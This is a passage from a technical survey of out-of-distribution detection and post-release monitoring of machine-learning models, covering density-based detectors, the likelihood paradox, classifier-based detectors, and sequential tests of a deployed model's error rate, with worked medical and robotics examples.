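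p_train(x) = Σ_g π_g p(x|g),

where π_g is the share of group g. If the groups look different, a typical member of a rare group gets a low density simply because π_g is small.

In the example with scanners A and B, suppose the density model uses one measurement, which follows a bell curve for each scanner. The two curves have the same width and are far apart. Since A supplied 95 per cent of the training images and B supplied 5 per cent, an average image from B has one-nineteenth the density of an average image from A. A threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent flags 1.4 per cent of A's images and 73 per cent of B's. At the hospital that uses the scanners equally, the system would abstain on 37 per cent of images, although they all come from scanners in the training set.

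The group's share matters less for whole images, because a factor of 19 lowers the log density by only about 3, and the log densities of ordinary images with thousands of pixels can differ by far more. However, the density model also has fewer of B's images to learn from, and a poor fit can lower their scores further.

Some of this abstention is justified, because the diagnostic model also has few examples from B, and Azizmalayeri's hospital models made worse predictions for out-of-distribution patients. But the threshold doesn't depend on whether 500 images were enough for the diagnostic model to learn from. If the fallback is a radiologist with a two-day backlog, patients scanned on B wait while the others get an immediate answer. If a skin-lesion app falls back on a message telling the user to see a doctor, people with darker skin may get little else from it.

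When the files record the scanner, developers can use held-back images from each scanner to set a separate threshold for it, so that both scanners have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. They could also weight the training images by their density ratios when fitting the density model. Neither method works for groups that the data doesn't identify, and neither makes the diagnoses on images from scanner B more accurate.

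Abstaining when confidence is low can also harm rare groups by widening the accuracy gap between them and other groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, all known to contain shortcuts. As they raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy improved on all five, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. When a system judging whether one sentence follows from another abstained on half of all cases, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent. The next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 per cent, widening the gap from 12 to 20 percentage points. When a system identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities abstained more, the worst group's accuracy fell.

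Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstention removes cases with margins near zero. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is 1, removing everything between −1 and 1 raises accuracy from 84 to 96 per cent. If the average is −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40 to 32 per cent, because a larger share of the remaining answers are confident mistakes.

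In one of their X-ray groups, patients had fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other device, much like the earlier example of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. A density threshold might not flag these patients, since an X-ray without a tube is ordinary. Jones and colleagues got better results by first training the model with group DRO, which made accuracy similar across groups. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, but the training required group labels.

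### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A hospital flags unfamiliar images to prevent wrong diagnoses. Suppose the model in the alarm example is wrong on 4.6 per cent of familiar inputs and half of the unfamiliar ones. It then makes about 455 errors a day on familiar inputs and 50 on unfamiliar ones. The detector stops 45 of the 50. If its false alarms are unrelated to the model's errors, it also stops about 23 of the 455 by chance. It therefore catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar inputs but only 13 per cent of the errors, and it withholds more than 500 correct answers a day.

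The detector can still be useful. The hospital can plan for errors on familiar inputs because the test score already reflects them, but it can't predict how many errors will occur on unfamiliar inputs. However, the detection rate a vendor reports doesn't measure how many mistakes the detector prevents.

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues score these two tasks separately in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021). If a monitor flags a familiar image that the classifier would have got wrong, they count that as a false alarm for detection but a success for safety. They tested three monitors, one examining the classifier's inputs, one its internal values and one its outputs, on 79 data sets that included new classes, noise, sensor failures and deliberate attacks. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. This is strong evidence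 that a monitor should be tested rather than assumed to work, though three monitors for image classifiers can't represent every method.

### Translating strange inputs into familiar ones

In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) use a generative model but do not base abstention on the density. Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes the camera image unfamiliar but doesn't change where the walls are, while an unfamiliar obstacle could cause a collision. They therefore want the robot to become uncertain only when the unfamiliar part of the image affects its task.

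Their method has three steps. The encoder of a VAE turns the strange image x* into a range of plausible codes. The decoder, which has learned to produce only familiar images, turns samples of those codes into familiar counterparts x. A collision predictor then processes each counterpart. In simplified form, with A for the robot's planned actions,

p(y | x*, A) = ∫ p(y | x, A) p(x | x*) dx.

If the counterparts differ only in the colour of the ceiling, the predictions agree and the robot drives on. If some show a clear corridor and others an obstacle, the predictions disagree. The robot asks for help when μ − βσ is less than two seconds, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time to collision. A larger β makes the robot more cautious. Using several counterparts is essential because a car that picked a single best match for a foreign stop sign might choose a sign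 that means "go".

McAllister and colleagues tested the method in simulation, first with new wall and floor textures and then with traffic cones that were absent from training. They also used recordings from a real remote-controlled car, training on 53,018 short movements in one building and testing on 29,138 in another. They assumed a request for help always prevents a crash. The table shows the percentage of the real car's crashes that each method averted, depending on how much of the time the car drove itself.

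| Method | Autonomous 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE density score alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network with translation | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Dropout network | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Dropout network with translation | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with translation | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

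The density score did worse than chance. A car that stopped at random half of the time would avoid about half of its crashes, but the car using the density score avoided less than a quarter. This may be because an image taken just before the car hits a wall shows little except the wall, and a VAE can easily reproduce such a simple image. Adding the density score to the single network's stopping rule also reduced the share of crashes avoided from 85.3 to 81.3 per cent at 50 per cent autonomy.

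Translation helped when the car requested help often. At 50 per cent autonomy, it raised the share of crashes averted by 1.8 to 6.9 percentage points across the four types of predictor. At 90 per cent, which is closer to how people would want to use such a car, it made almost no difference to three of them and slightly worsened the ensemble's results. The choice of predictor mattered more than translation, since the ensemble without translation beat every other predictor with it.

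The method assumes that familiar and strange scenes vary in the same underlying ways, such as the positions of walls and obstacles. It also relies on an encoder that has never processed anything like the strange image. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that this encoder may fail, and they do not guarantee that the robot will respond correctly. In one example from the simulation with traffic cones, uncertainty rose when a cone came into view. But a decoder that has never produced a cone could instead replace it with empty floor in every sample, and the predictions would then all indicate a clear path. Similarly, a VAE trained without scans of a rare lung disease could redraw a patient's scan as healthy, so a hospital would need to test the method on real cases of that disease before relying on it.

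## Why density models misjudge unfamiliar inputs, and what the repairs achieve

A density threshold works only if the density model scores unfamiliar inputs lower than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that deep generative models can score the unfamiliar inputs higher, which later papers call the likelihood paradox. A hospital therefore can't assume that Bishop's threshold will work with a modern image model.

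### House numbers that outscored photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a type of normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained another model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The table gives the average scores in bits per value, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a higher density.

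| Model trained on | Images scored | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs used in training | 3.386 |
| Photographs | Held-back photographs | 3.464 |
| Photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | Held-back clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| House numbers | Held-back house numbers | 2.057 |

Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. The house numbers scored 1.075 bits per value higher than the photographs, which comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (units of natural logarithm), per image. The whole range of scores was higher, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. A threshold that passed 95 per cent of the photographs would pass nearly all the house numbers.

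An autoregressive model (PixelCNN) and a VAE gave the same result on both pairs of collections. Glow models trained on celebrity portraits or on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to their own training images. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. A model trained on house numbers assigned lower likelihoods to photographs, so the effect does not work in reverse.

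Images of a single colour got the highest scores, at 0.589 bits per value. A blank frame from a broken camera would therefore pass the threshold more easily than any real photograph.

### Density is not probability

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. Suppose that familiar images follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and that the density model is exactly right. The log density is

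log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values. For genuine samples this sum averages 3,072. For unfamiliar images with half the standard deviation, such as the same images at half the contrast, it averages 768. The unfamiliar images therefore score ½(3,072 − 768) = 1,152 nats higher on average.

The scores of genuine samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so a threshold on low density would flag none of the low-contrast images. Yet the chance that a genuine sample lies as close to the centre as these images do is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁴, because there is very little volume near the centre. Nearly all genuine samples lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre.

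Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. Photographs and house numbers have roughly the same average image, but house numbers vary less around it. For two collections with the same mean, the difference in average score is approximately

E_new[log p] − E_train[log p] ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_new − Σ_train) ).

Here Σ_new and Σ_train are the covariance matrices of the two collections, and H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the mean. In a flow that expands or compresses every image by the same amount, the curvature is negative for any parameters, so the less varied collection scores higher. The researchers built such a flow, and the house numbers scored higher. Moving the pixel values towards grey also raised the scores of both collections, as the formula predicts.

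The variance of single pixels explains only a small part of the gap. The house numbers' variance is 80, 89 and 79 per cent of the photographs' in the three colour channels. A model that treated every value as an independent Gaussian would therefore give the house numbers an advantage of about 270 nats, compared with 2,290 in Glow. The rest probably comes from how neighbouring pixels vary together.

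### What flows learn from images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that flows represent images largely through correlations between nearby pixels rather than through what the images depict. Many flows consist of coupling layers, each of which rescales and shifts half of the values by amounts that depend on the other half. A layer can lower the training loss by predicting pixels from their neighbours, which works on almost any smooth image. In one flow trained on ImageNet photographs, the coupling layers transformed unfamiliar celebrity portraits in the same way as the training images.

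Images of house numbers often have large areas of even colour, where neighbouring pixels are easy to predict. A blank image is even easier to predict, which is consistent with its having the highest score. An advantage of 1.075 bits per value is about what a model would gain by predicting each value twice as precisely.

Kirichenko and colleagues changed the design of the coupling layers so that the flow had to learn more about its training images, and detection improved. This is good evidence that the architecture contributes to the paradox, but it can't be the only cause, because PixelCNN and the VAE have no coupling layers. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used a residual flow, which also has none. It distinguished clothing from digits fairly well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its AUC for photographs and house numbers was 0.03, meaning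 that a random house number scored higher than a random photograph 97 per cent of the time.

### Density depends on the scale of measurement

Järve and colleagues' point about scale also applies to a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. Then x = 0.9 has a density of 1.8, and x = 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the lower value looks more unusual. If an engineer records y = x⁴ instead, the density becomes

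p(y) = 2x / (4x³) = 1 / (2x²).

The same two cases now have densities of 0.62 and 50, and the higher value looks more unusual. Nothing about the cases has changed.

Most image files store brightness on a curved scale, and converting them to a scale proportional to the amount of light changes each image's density by a different amount. If the conversion changes one image's log-density by 0.1 nats per value more than another's, the difference totals about 307 nats for images with 3,072 values.

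Le Lan and Dinh (2021) state their general conclusion in their title, *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*. Their argument shows that a density score has no fixed meaning, but predicting that house numbers will outscore photographs also requires knowing which images are simple on the scale in use.

### An error too small to measure

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding failures in out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models*, find estimation error a more plausible explanation than high-dimensional geometry. A collection of animal and vehicle images contains no house numbers, so its true density at an image of a house number should be practically zero. On this view, a model that assigns house numbers a high density has estimated that density incorrectly.

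A tiny error is enough. Suppose that a model is perfect except that it gives a millionth of its probability to house numbers:

p_model(x) = 0.999999 p_train(x) + 0.000001 p_house(x).

Mixing in p_house with a weight of one millionth lowers the log-density of each photograph by about a millionth of a nat, which no test on held-back photographs could detect. Only about one in a million of the images the mixture generated would show a house number. But multiplying a density by a millionth lowers its logarithm by only 13.8 nats, or 0.0065 bits per value. If p_house were as good as the Glow model trained on house numbers, house numbers would score about 2.06 bits per value under the mixture, far better than the photographs' 3.46.

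Training does little to prevent such errors, because the loss is an average over the training images and barely depends on the density elsewhere. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained flows of different sizes on celebrity portraits and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. As the flows fitted the portraits better, detection improved at first and then got worse.

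The same formula could also describe a model that makes no error. If one in a million training images were a house number, the scores would be correct and the threshold would still fail. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the unfamiliar inputs could occur in the training distribution. It is reasonable to assume that they couldn't for CIFAR-10, but this is less clear for a hospital's archive, which may contain a few blank or misfiled images.

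The explanations are compatible. Averaging five Glow models would have reduced an error that varied randomly between them, so they must share the error. A common reliance on neighbouring pixels would produce such an error. The Gaussian example shows that even without this error, a density threshold would not be safe in general.

### What the older repairs assume

Each of the main repairs changes the score in a way that depends on an assumption about unfamiliar inputs.

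A likelihood ratio compares the density model with a second model of images in general:

score = log p_train(x) − log p_background(x).

If both models give simple images high scores, subtracting one score from the other should cancel this effect. This works with the right background model. The Glow model trained on house numbers scores them 0.33 bits per value better than the model trained on photographs, or about 1,020 bits per image, so the ratio would identify them easily. But the background model has to describe the unfamiliar inputs well, and developers must choose it before they know what those inputs will be.

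A complexity correction replaces the background model with an ordinary file compressor such as PNG and adds the compressed length of the image, L(x), to the log density. A blank image has a very high density but compresses to almost nothing, so its total is unremarkable. The correction depends on the compressor using the same regularities that raise the density.

A typicality test flags scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. It measures the distance

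| log p_train(x) − average log p_train |,

where the average is over familiar images. In the Gaussian example it would catch every low-contrast image, because their scores are about 29 standard deviations from the average. It fails if the unfamiliar images happen to have about the same density as the familiar ones.

Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on the feature one measures. In the Gaussian example, a blank image is atypical because its distance from the centre is 0 instead of 55. But the average of its values is typical, because genuine samples also have an average close to 0. An image in which every value is 1 has a typical distance but an atypical average.

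Local-dimension tests, which Kamkari and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimate the number of directions in which an image can vary while remaining plausible under the model. If there are few, the density falls quickly in most directions, and the region around the image contains little probability even if the density at the image is high. The tests assume that high-scoring unfamiliar images vary in fewer ways than familiar ones, as house numbers do compared with photographs. They could therefore miss an unfamiliar image that is as complex as the familiar ones.

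Kim and Yoon compared several repairs on the same residual flow, using ten pairs of image collections. The table gives the AUCs for five of the pairs, with the familiar collection named first. The last two rows show Kim and Yoon's own method and the similarity measure it relies on.

| Method | Photographs, house numbers | Portraits, house numbers | Photographs, portraits | Portraits, photographs | Digits, clothing |
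|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Noise scaled by similarity | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The older repairs helped most with the best-known pair, photographs and house numbers. But each of them did worse than chance on at least one of the ten pairs, as did a second typicality test and a combination of several statistics. A developer who tested a repair only on the best-known pair would get a misleading impression of it.

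Diffusion reconstruction depends on the model being able to restore familiar images but not unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the score. It did reasonably well at detecting unfamiliar plants and animals but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures such as stripes. The model often restored these textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. It had evidently learned to remove noise from images in general, just as flows learn to predict pixels in general.

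### Entropy, flow diagnostics and circuits

Three papers from 2026 try different approaches. Kim and Yoon start from a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and P_θ the model. Then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

The entropy H measures how varied a distribution is. A threshold works only if the left-hand side is positive, but it becomes negative if the unfamiliar images have much lower entropy than the familiar ones. In the Gaussian example, the entropy difference gives the unfamiliar images an advantage of 2,129 nats, and the divergence between the distributions reduces it by 977, which leaves the same advantage of 1,152.

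Adding noise raises an image's entropy. When Kim and Yoon added noise only to the house numbers, the AUC of a Glow model trained on photographs rose from very low to almost 1. The noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In use, nobody knows in advance which images are unfamiliar, so their method compares each new image with the training images, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It finds the highest similarity, λ, adds noise with a standard deviation proportional to 1 − λ, and scores the noisy image with the flow.

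The AUC was at least 0.92 on all ten pairs, but the flow seems to have contributed almost nothing. Similarity alone matched or beat the full method on nine of the pairs, and the results were just as good when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that test, the flow was measuring the amount of noise, which the similarity had already determined.

Kim and Yoon also tested deliberately poor similarity values, which had an AUC of about 0.76 alone. Adding the flow raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the flow was trained on house numbers, and its unmodified likelihood alone had an AUC of at least 0.995 on the same pairs. Kim and Yoon explicitly do not claim to improve on similarity alone. Their work is more valuable as an explanation of the paradox than as a detector.

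Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the paradox in speech models too. The likelihood of a continuous flow, like that of a diffusion model, includes the total expansion along a path between noise and data. In a recording, background noise and the speaker's voice can dominate this total. They therefore calculate the expansion only for the part of the recording that contains one speech sound, and use the rest as context. Their measures beat likelihood-based ones at detecting mispronounced sounds in a real benchmark. The method suits problems where developers already know which part of the input to examine.

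The third approach uses probabilistic circuits, models that build a distribution over many variables from simpler distributions over a few of them. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, record the likelihood at many points inside the circuit as well as overall. A shift in two variables can then show up in the part of the circuit that covers them, even if it barely changes the overall likelihood. On tabular data and handwritten digits, they report better detection than with the overall likelihood or a typicality test. The method currently handles only discrete variables, and it tests cases in batches, so a clinic couldn't use it to decide whether to withhold one patient's prediction.

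A 2026 paper by Kim, Phee and Yoon examines why the paradox rarely appears in tabular data. Hospitals that use tables of records may therefore have less reason to worry about it.

### Detecting changes in the sensor

Relying on fine detail is a weakness when the unfamiliar images show new objects, but it could be useful when the camera or scanner has changed. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, designed a flow to detect such changes. They use "covariate shift" as image researchers do, here to mean changes such as noise, blur or lighting.

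Their method, CovariateFlow, first blurs the image slightly to obtain its coarse content, x_L. Subtracting this from the original leaves the fine detail, x_H. The flow then learns

log p(x_H | x_L),

the density of the fine detail given the coarse content. A patch of sky should have less detail than a patch of grass, so the same grain can be normal in one and suspicious in the other. The model is small, with fewer than a million parameters, because it doesn't have to learn what the pictures show.

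Viviers and colleagues also changed the score. Log-likelihood detected noise well but rated blurred images and images with altered colours as highly probable. A form of typicality, based on how steeply the log-likelihood changes when the image changes slightly, had the opposite strengths. They therefore measured how far each quantity lies from its training average, in standard deviations, and added the two distances:

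score(x) = |log p(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + | ‖∇ log p(x)‖ − μ_T | / σ_T.

Here μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood on the training images, and μ_T and σ_T are those of the steepness. A high score means an unfamiliar image.

They trained each model on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones. The tests used 19 types of corruption for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet200 (200 ImageNet classes), each at five levels of severity. The table gives average AUCs.

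| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|
| CovariateFlow, combined score | 0.749 | 0.723 |
| CovariateFlow, log-likelihood | 0.583 | 0.255 |
| CovariateFlow, typicality | 0.455 | 0.618 |
| Glow, combined score | 0.693 | 0.645 |
| Glow, log-likelihood | 0.577 | 0.362 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 0.675 | 0.629 |

CovariateFlow with the combined score detected corruption best. The score contributed more than the model did, since Glow with the combined score beat CovariateFlow with either single score on both collections. Log-likelihood did much worse on ImageNet200 because that test has fewer kinds of noise. A single-number comparison of detectors therefore depends heavily on which corruptions the researchers include.

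These figures are still low for a safety monitor. At a threshold where CovariateFlow classified 95 per cent of one kind of image correctly, it misclassified about 60 per cent of the other. Its AUCs were 0.82 and 0.80 on severe corruption, but only 0.66 and 0.64 on the mildest. Mild corruption may matter less, though some classifiers could be sensitive to it. The researchers compared blur filters on the corrupted ImageNet200 images, so the result with the best filter may be slightly optimistic.

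The score also takes more time and memory to compute than a likelihood alone, because the steepness has to be calculated separately for each image. Scores rose with severity but at different rates for different corruptions, so a hospital could not use one scale to compare a blurred X-ray with a noisy one. CovariateFlow's training set must also include all the normal variation between cameras, or the method would flag harmless differences.

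### Detectors built on a classifier

Many detectors don't use a density model of the input. They use the classifier that a hospital already has. One kind flags an image if the classifier's confidence is low, as the reject option does. Another relies on its features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. A common version measures the Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class,

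min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the image's feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The distance counts a difference for more if familiar images seldom vary in that direction.

Detectors based on features may do much better on the well-known examples, because features can leave out the pixel-level detail that misleads density models. The similarity measure in Kim and Yoon's table is one such detector, with an AUC of almost 1 for telling photographs from house numbers. But its features came from a network trained on all of ImageNet, and portraits are easy to tell from house numbers. A hospital is more likely to need to tell one chest scanner's images from another's.

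Li and colleagues argue that a confidence score shows whether the classifier is unsure which of its classes to choose, and a feature distance shows whether the input has unusual features, but neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution. They trained one network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks.

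Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. Using features from networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This classifier was an oracle, since a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. It still made mistakes on a collection of new but similar classes. Even with the largest network, which had been trained on internet-scale data, its AUC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

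They overstate slightly in calling this shortfall irreducible, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. But a detector with no examples of the unfamiliar images is unlikely to beat the oracle by much.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers chose the most useful directions in the feature space for each set of unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing which kinds of unfamiliar images the system will receive.

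Confidence scores did no better. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Confidence was low for familiar photographs that were ambiguous because they showed objects from different ImageNet classes, and the scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6.

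Li and colleagues also tested common remedies. One trains the classifier to be uncertain about a set of irrelevant images. This improved detection in most of their tests, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes in changed conditions by more than 10 per cent. Another adds a class for "anything else", which in one test had cups and skyscrapers as examples. A network trained on this class along with keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks with more varied training data did better, but the problem remained.

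### The same objection to density models

Li and colleagues make a related argument against generative models. The best test uses the likelihood ratio p_new(x)/p_train(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves of the same width, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect density model of the familiar values has an AUC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits those values badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, so it achieves the best possible AUC, 0.92.

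The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of ImageNet photographs, then gradually made its covariance matrix less accurate. As the mixture's fit to the familiar images worsened, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones. A developer who chooses the density model with the highest likelihood on held-out data may therefore choose a worse detector.

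A perfect model can also be too detailed. Suppose half of the training images show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a dog as about 100 times as unusual as a cat, which doesn't help to detect an unfamiliar input such as an aeroplane. The right level of detail depends on which differences matter to the user, and the training images don't contain that information.

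The argument shows that no detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input without assumptions about what those inputs will be. Detectors may still be useful, because a hospital mainly wants to prevent wrong diagnoses, and an image from a new scanner needs no alarm if the model reads it correctly. Li and colleagues themselves say that many users would rather have a model that copes with such changes than one that flags them.

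For example, they tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and its confidence scores could not distinguish its usual texts from sentences based on image captions. The task was the same for both, so this failure does harm only if the model also misjudges the caption-based sentences, and they did not report whether it does.

A detector that is poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs can therefore still be useful. In the earlier alarm example, a detector that caught 90 per cent of unfamiliar inputs stopped only about 68 of the model's 505 daily errors. Suppose a confidence threshold with the same false-alarm rate catches just 34 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, but flags half of the 50 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 40 per cent of the 455 errors on familiar ones. It would stop 25 + 182 = 207 errors, about three times as many.

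Developers have to measure whether a real detector does this well. The monitors in Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark were no better than random, while the ensemble on McAllister and colleagues' robot car prevented most of its crashes. Developers can label a sample of cases from each condition they expect, such as a new scanner, and count how many of the model's errors each detector flags. If they compare detectors only on how well each distinguishes two image collections, they may reject the one that would prevent more wrong diagnoses.

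A confidence threshold will still miss confident mistakes, such as the dogs the network labelled trucks. Simple rules can catch some of these more reliably than any score. A child's scan may get ordinary scores from both the classifier and the density model, but a rule can send it to a radiologist based on the date of birth in the patient's file alone.

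## Monitoring after release and acting on alarms

Checks before release compare fixed samples, but once a system is live, cases arrive one after another and their mix can change on any day. A radiologist may confirm a pneumonia within hours, but a lender can wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and many outcomes never reach the people who run the model. The people running the model also want to check the results repeatedly, which ordinary statistical tests do not allow for.

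### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A daily test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm on about 5 per cent of the days when nothing has changed. A team that runs one can expect 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year, and has a 51 per cent chance of at least one in the first two weeks.

Suppose a hospital labels 200 X-rays a day to check a model that normally has an error rate of 4.6 per cent. An alarm set at 15 or more errors goes off on 4.4 per cent of ordinary days. If the error rate rises to 10 per cent, it goes off on 91 per cent of days. The hospital can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 per cent by dividing that 5 per cent among the 365 daily tests, but this raises the threshold to 23 errors and lowers the chance of detecting the same rise on a given day to 27 per cent. This correction wastes information because each test ignores the results of earlier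 days. Ten days in a row with 20 errors each would raise no alarm, although together they would leave almost no doubt that the error rate had risen.

Pooling the data and repeating an ordinary test as they accumulate also fails, because repeated testing raises the chance of an error above the intended rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* by simulating a standard lower bound on an average, designed to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they calculated it once per sample. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point quickly exceeded 10 per cent.

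### Inputs, outputs and errors

A monitor can track three things:

| Quantity | Labels needed | What the monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | Changes in the outcomes of similar cases |
| Model's outputs | No | The same, and changes in inputs that the model ignores |
| Errors | Yes | Recent failures, and failures in small groups |

Two-sample tests on the inputs work the same way after release as before it, and can often trace a change to its source, such as a new scanner. Outputs are even easier to track. Counting sepsis alerts was enough to detect the surge in 2020, but not to determine how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

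Errors are the most direct measure, but the available labels can be misleading. Suppose a hospital follows up every patient the model flags and a random 10 per cent of the rest. If the model misses 50 cases of pneumonia, the hospital will learn of about five. It can correct for this by counting each of the five as ten, but only because it chose the 10 per cent at random. If it heard only about patients who came back, it wouldn't know how many missed cases each one represented.

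Treatment can also change the outcome. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have developed sepsis and early antibiotics prevent 30 of those cases, the records will show 10 correct alerts and 90 false ones. Monitoring based on these records could wrongly indicate that the system is failing.

A model can start failing badly for a small group of patients while its overall error rate barely changes. If a group makes up 1 per cent of patients and its error rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall rate rises by only 0.45 percentage points. A hospital can monitor important groups separately, but with 20 monitors it must set stricter thresholds to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

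### When a shift is harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected loss by more than a chosen tolerance ε:

R_use(f) > R_train(f) + ε.

Many shifts don't harm a model's performance. In one simulation, a change in the frequencies of two classes could raise or lower the error rate, depending on their frequencies in training. In a test of a network on handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion, only moving the digits within the image consistently did harm, although it looked the least serious to a person. In another test, fog over photographs consistently harmed the coverage of prediction sets only at its heaviest setting.

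An alarm on the inputs is a reason to check some labels, but it is seldom enough to justify retraining. Setting the tolerance means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable, so clinicians should help with this. They can also choose the loss. If a missed pneumonia counts as 1 and an unnecessary follow-up as 0.1, the monitor will respond mainly to missed cases.

### A sequential test of the error rate

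Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that people can check as often as they like. It has four steps:

1. Choose the tolerance ε and the acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From labelled cases collected before release, calculate an upper bound U on the original error rate that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
3. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound L_t on the error rate in use. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, all of these lower bounds must be correct, however many there are.
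4. Raise an alarm the first time L_t > U + ε.

If there is no harmful shift, the test can raise an alarm only when one of the bounds is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ even if the test runs forever.

The third step is the difficult one. One solution treats the data as a series of bets. To test whether the error rate could be as low as m, start with one unit of imaginary money and multiply it after each case by

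1 + λ(e − m),

where e is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is m or lower, the bets make no profit on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 40 units to 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. Once it does reach 40, the test rules out m. The lower bound L_t is the highest rate ruled out so far.

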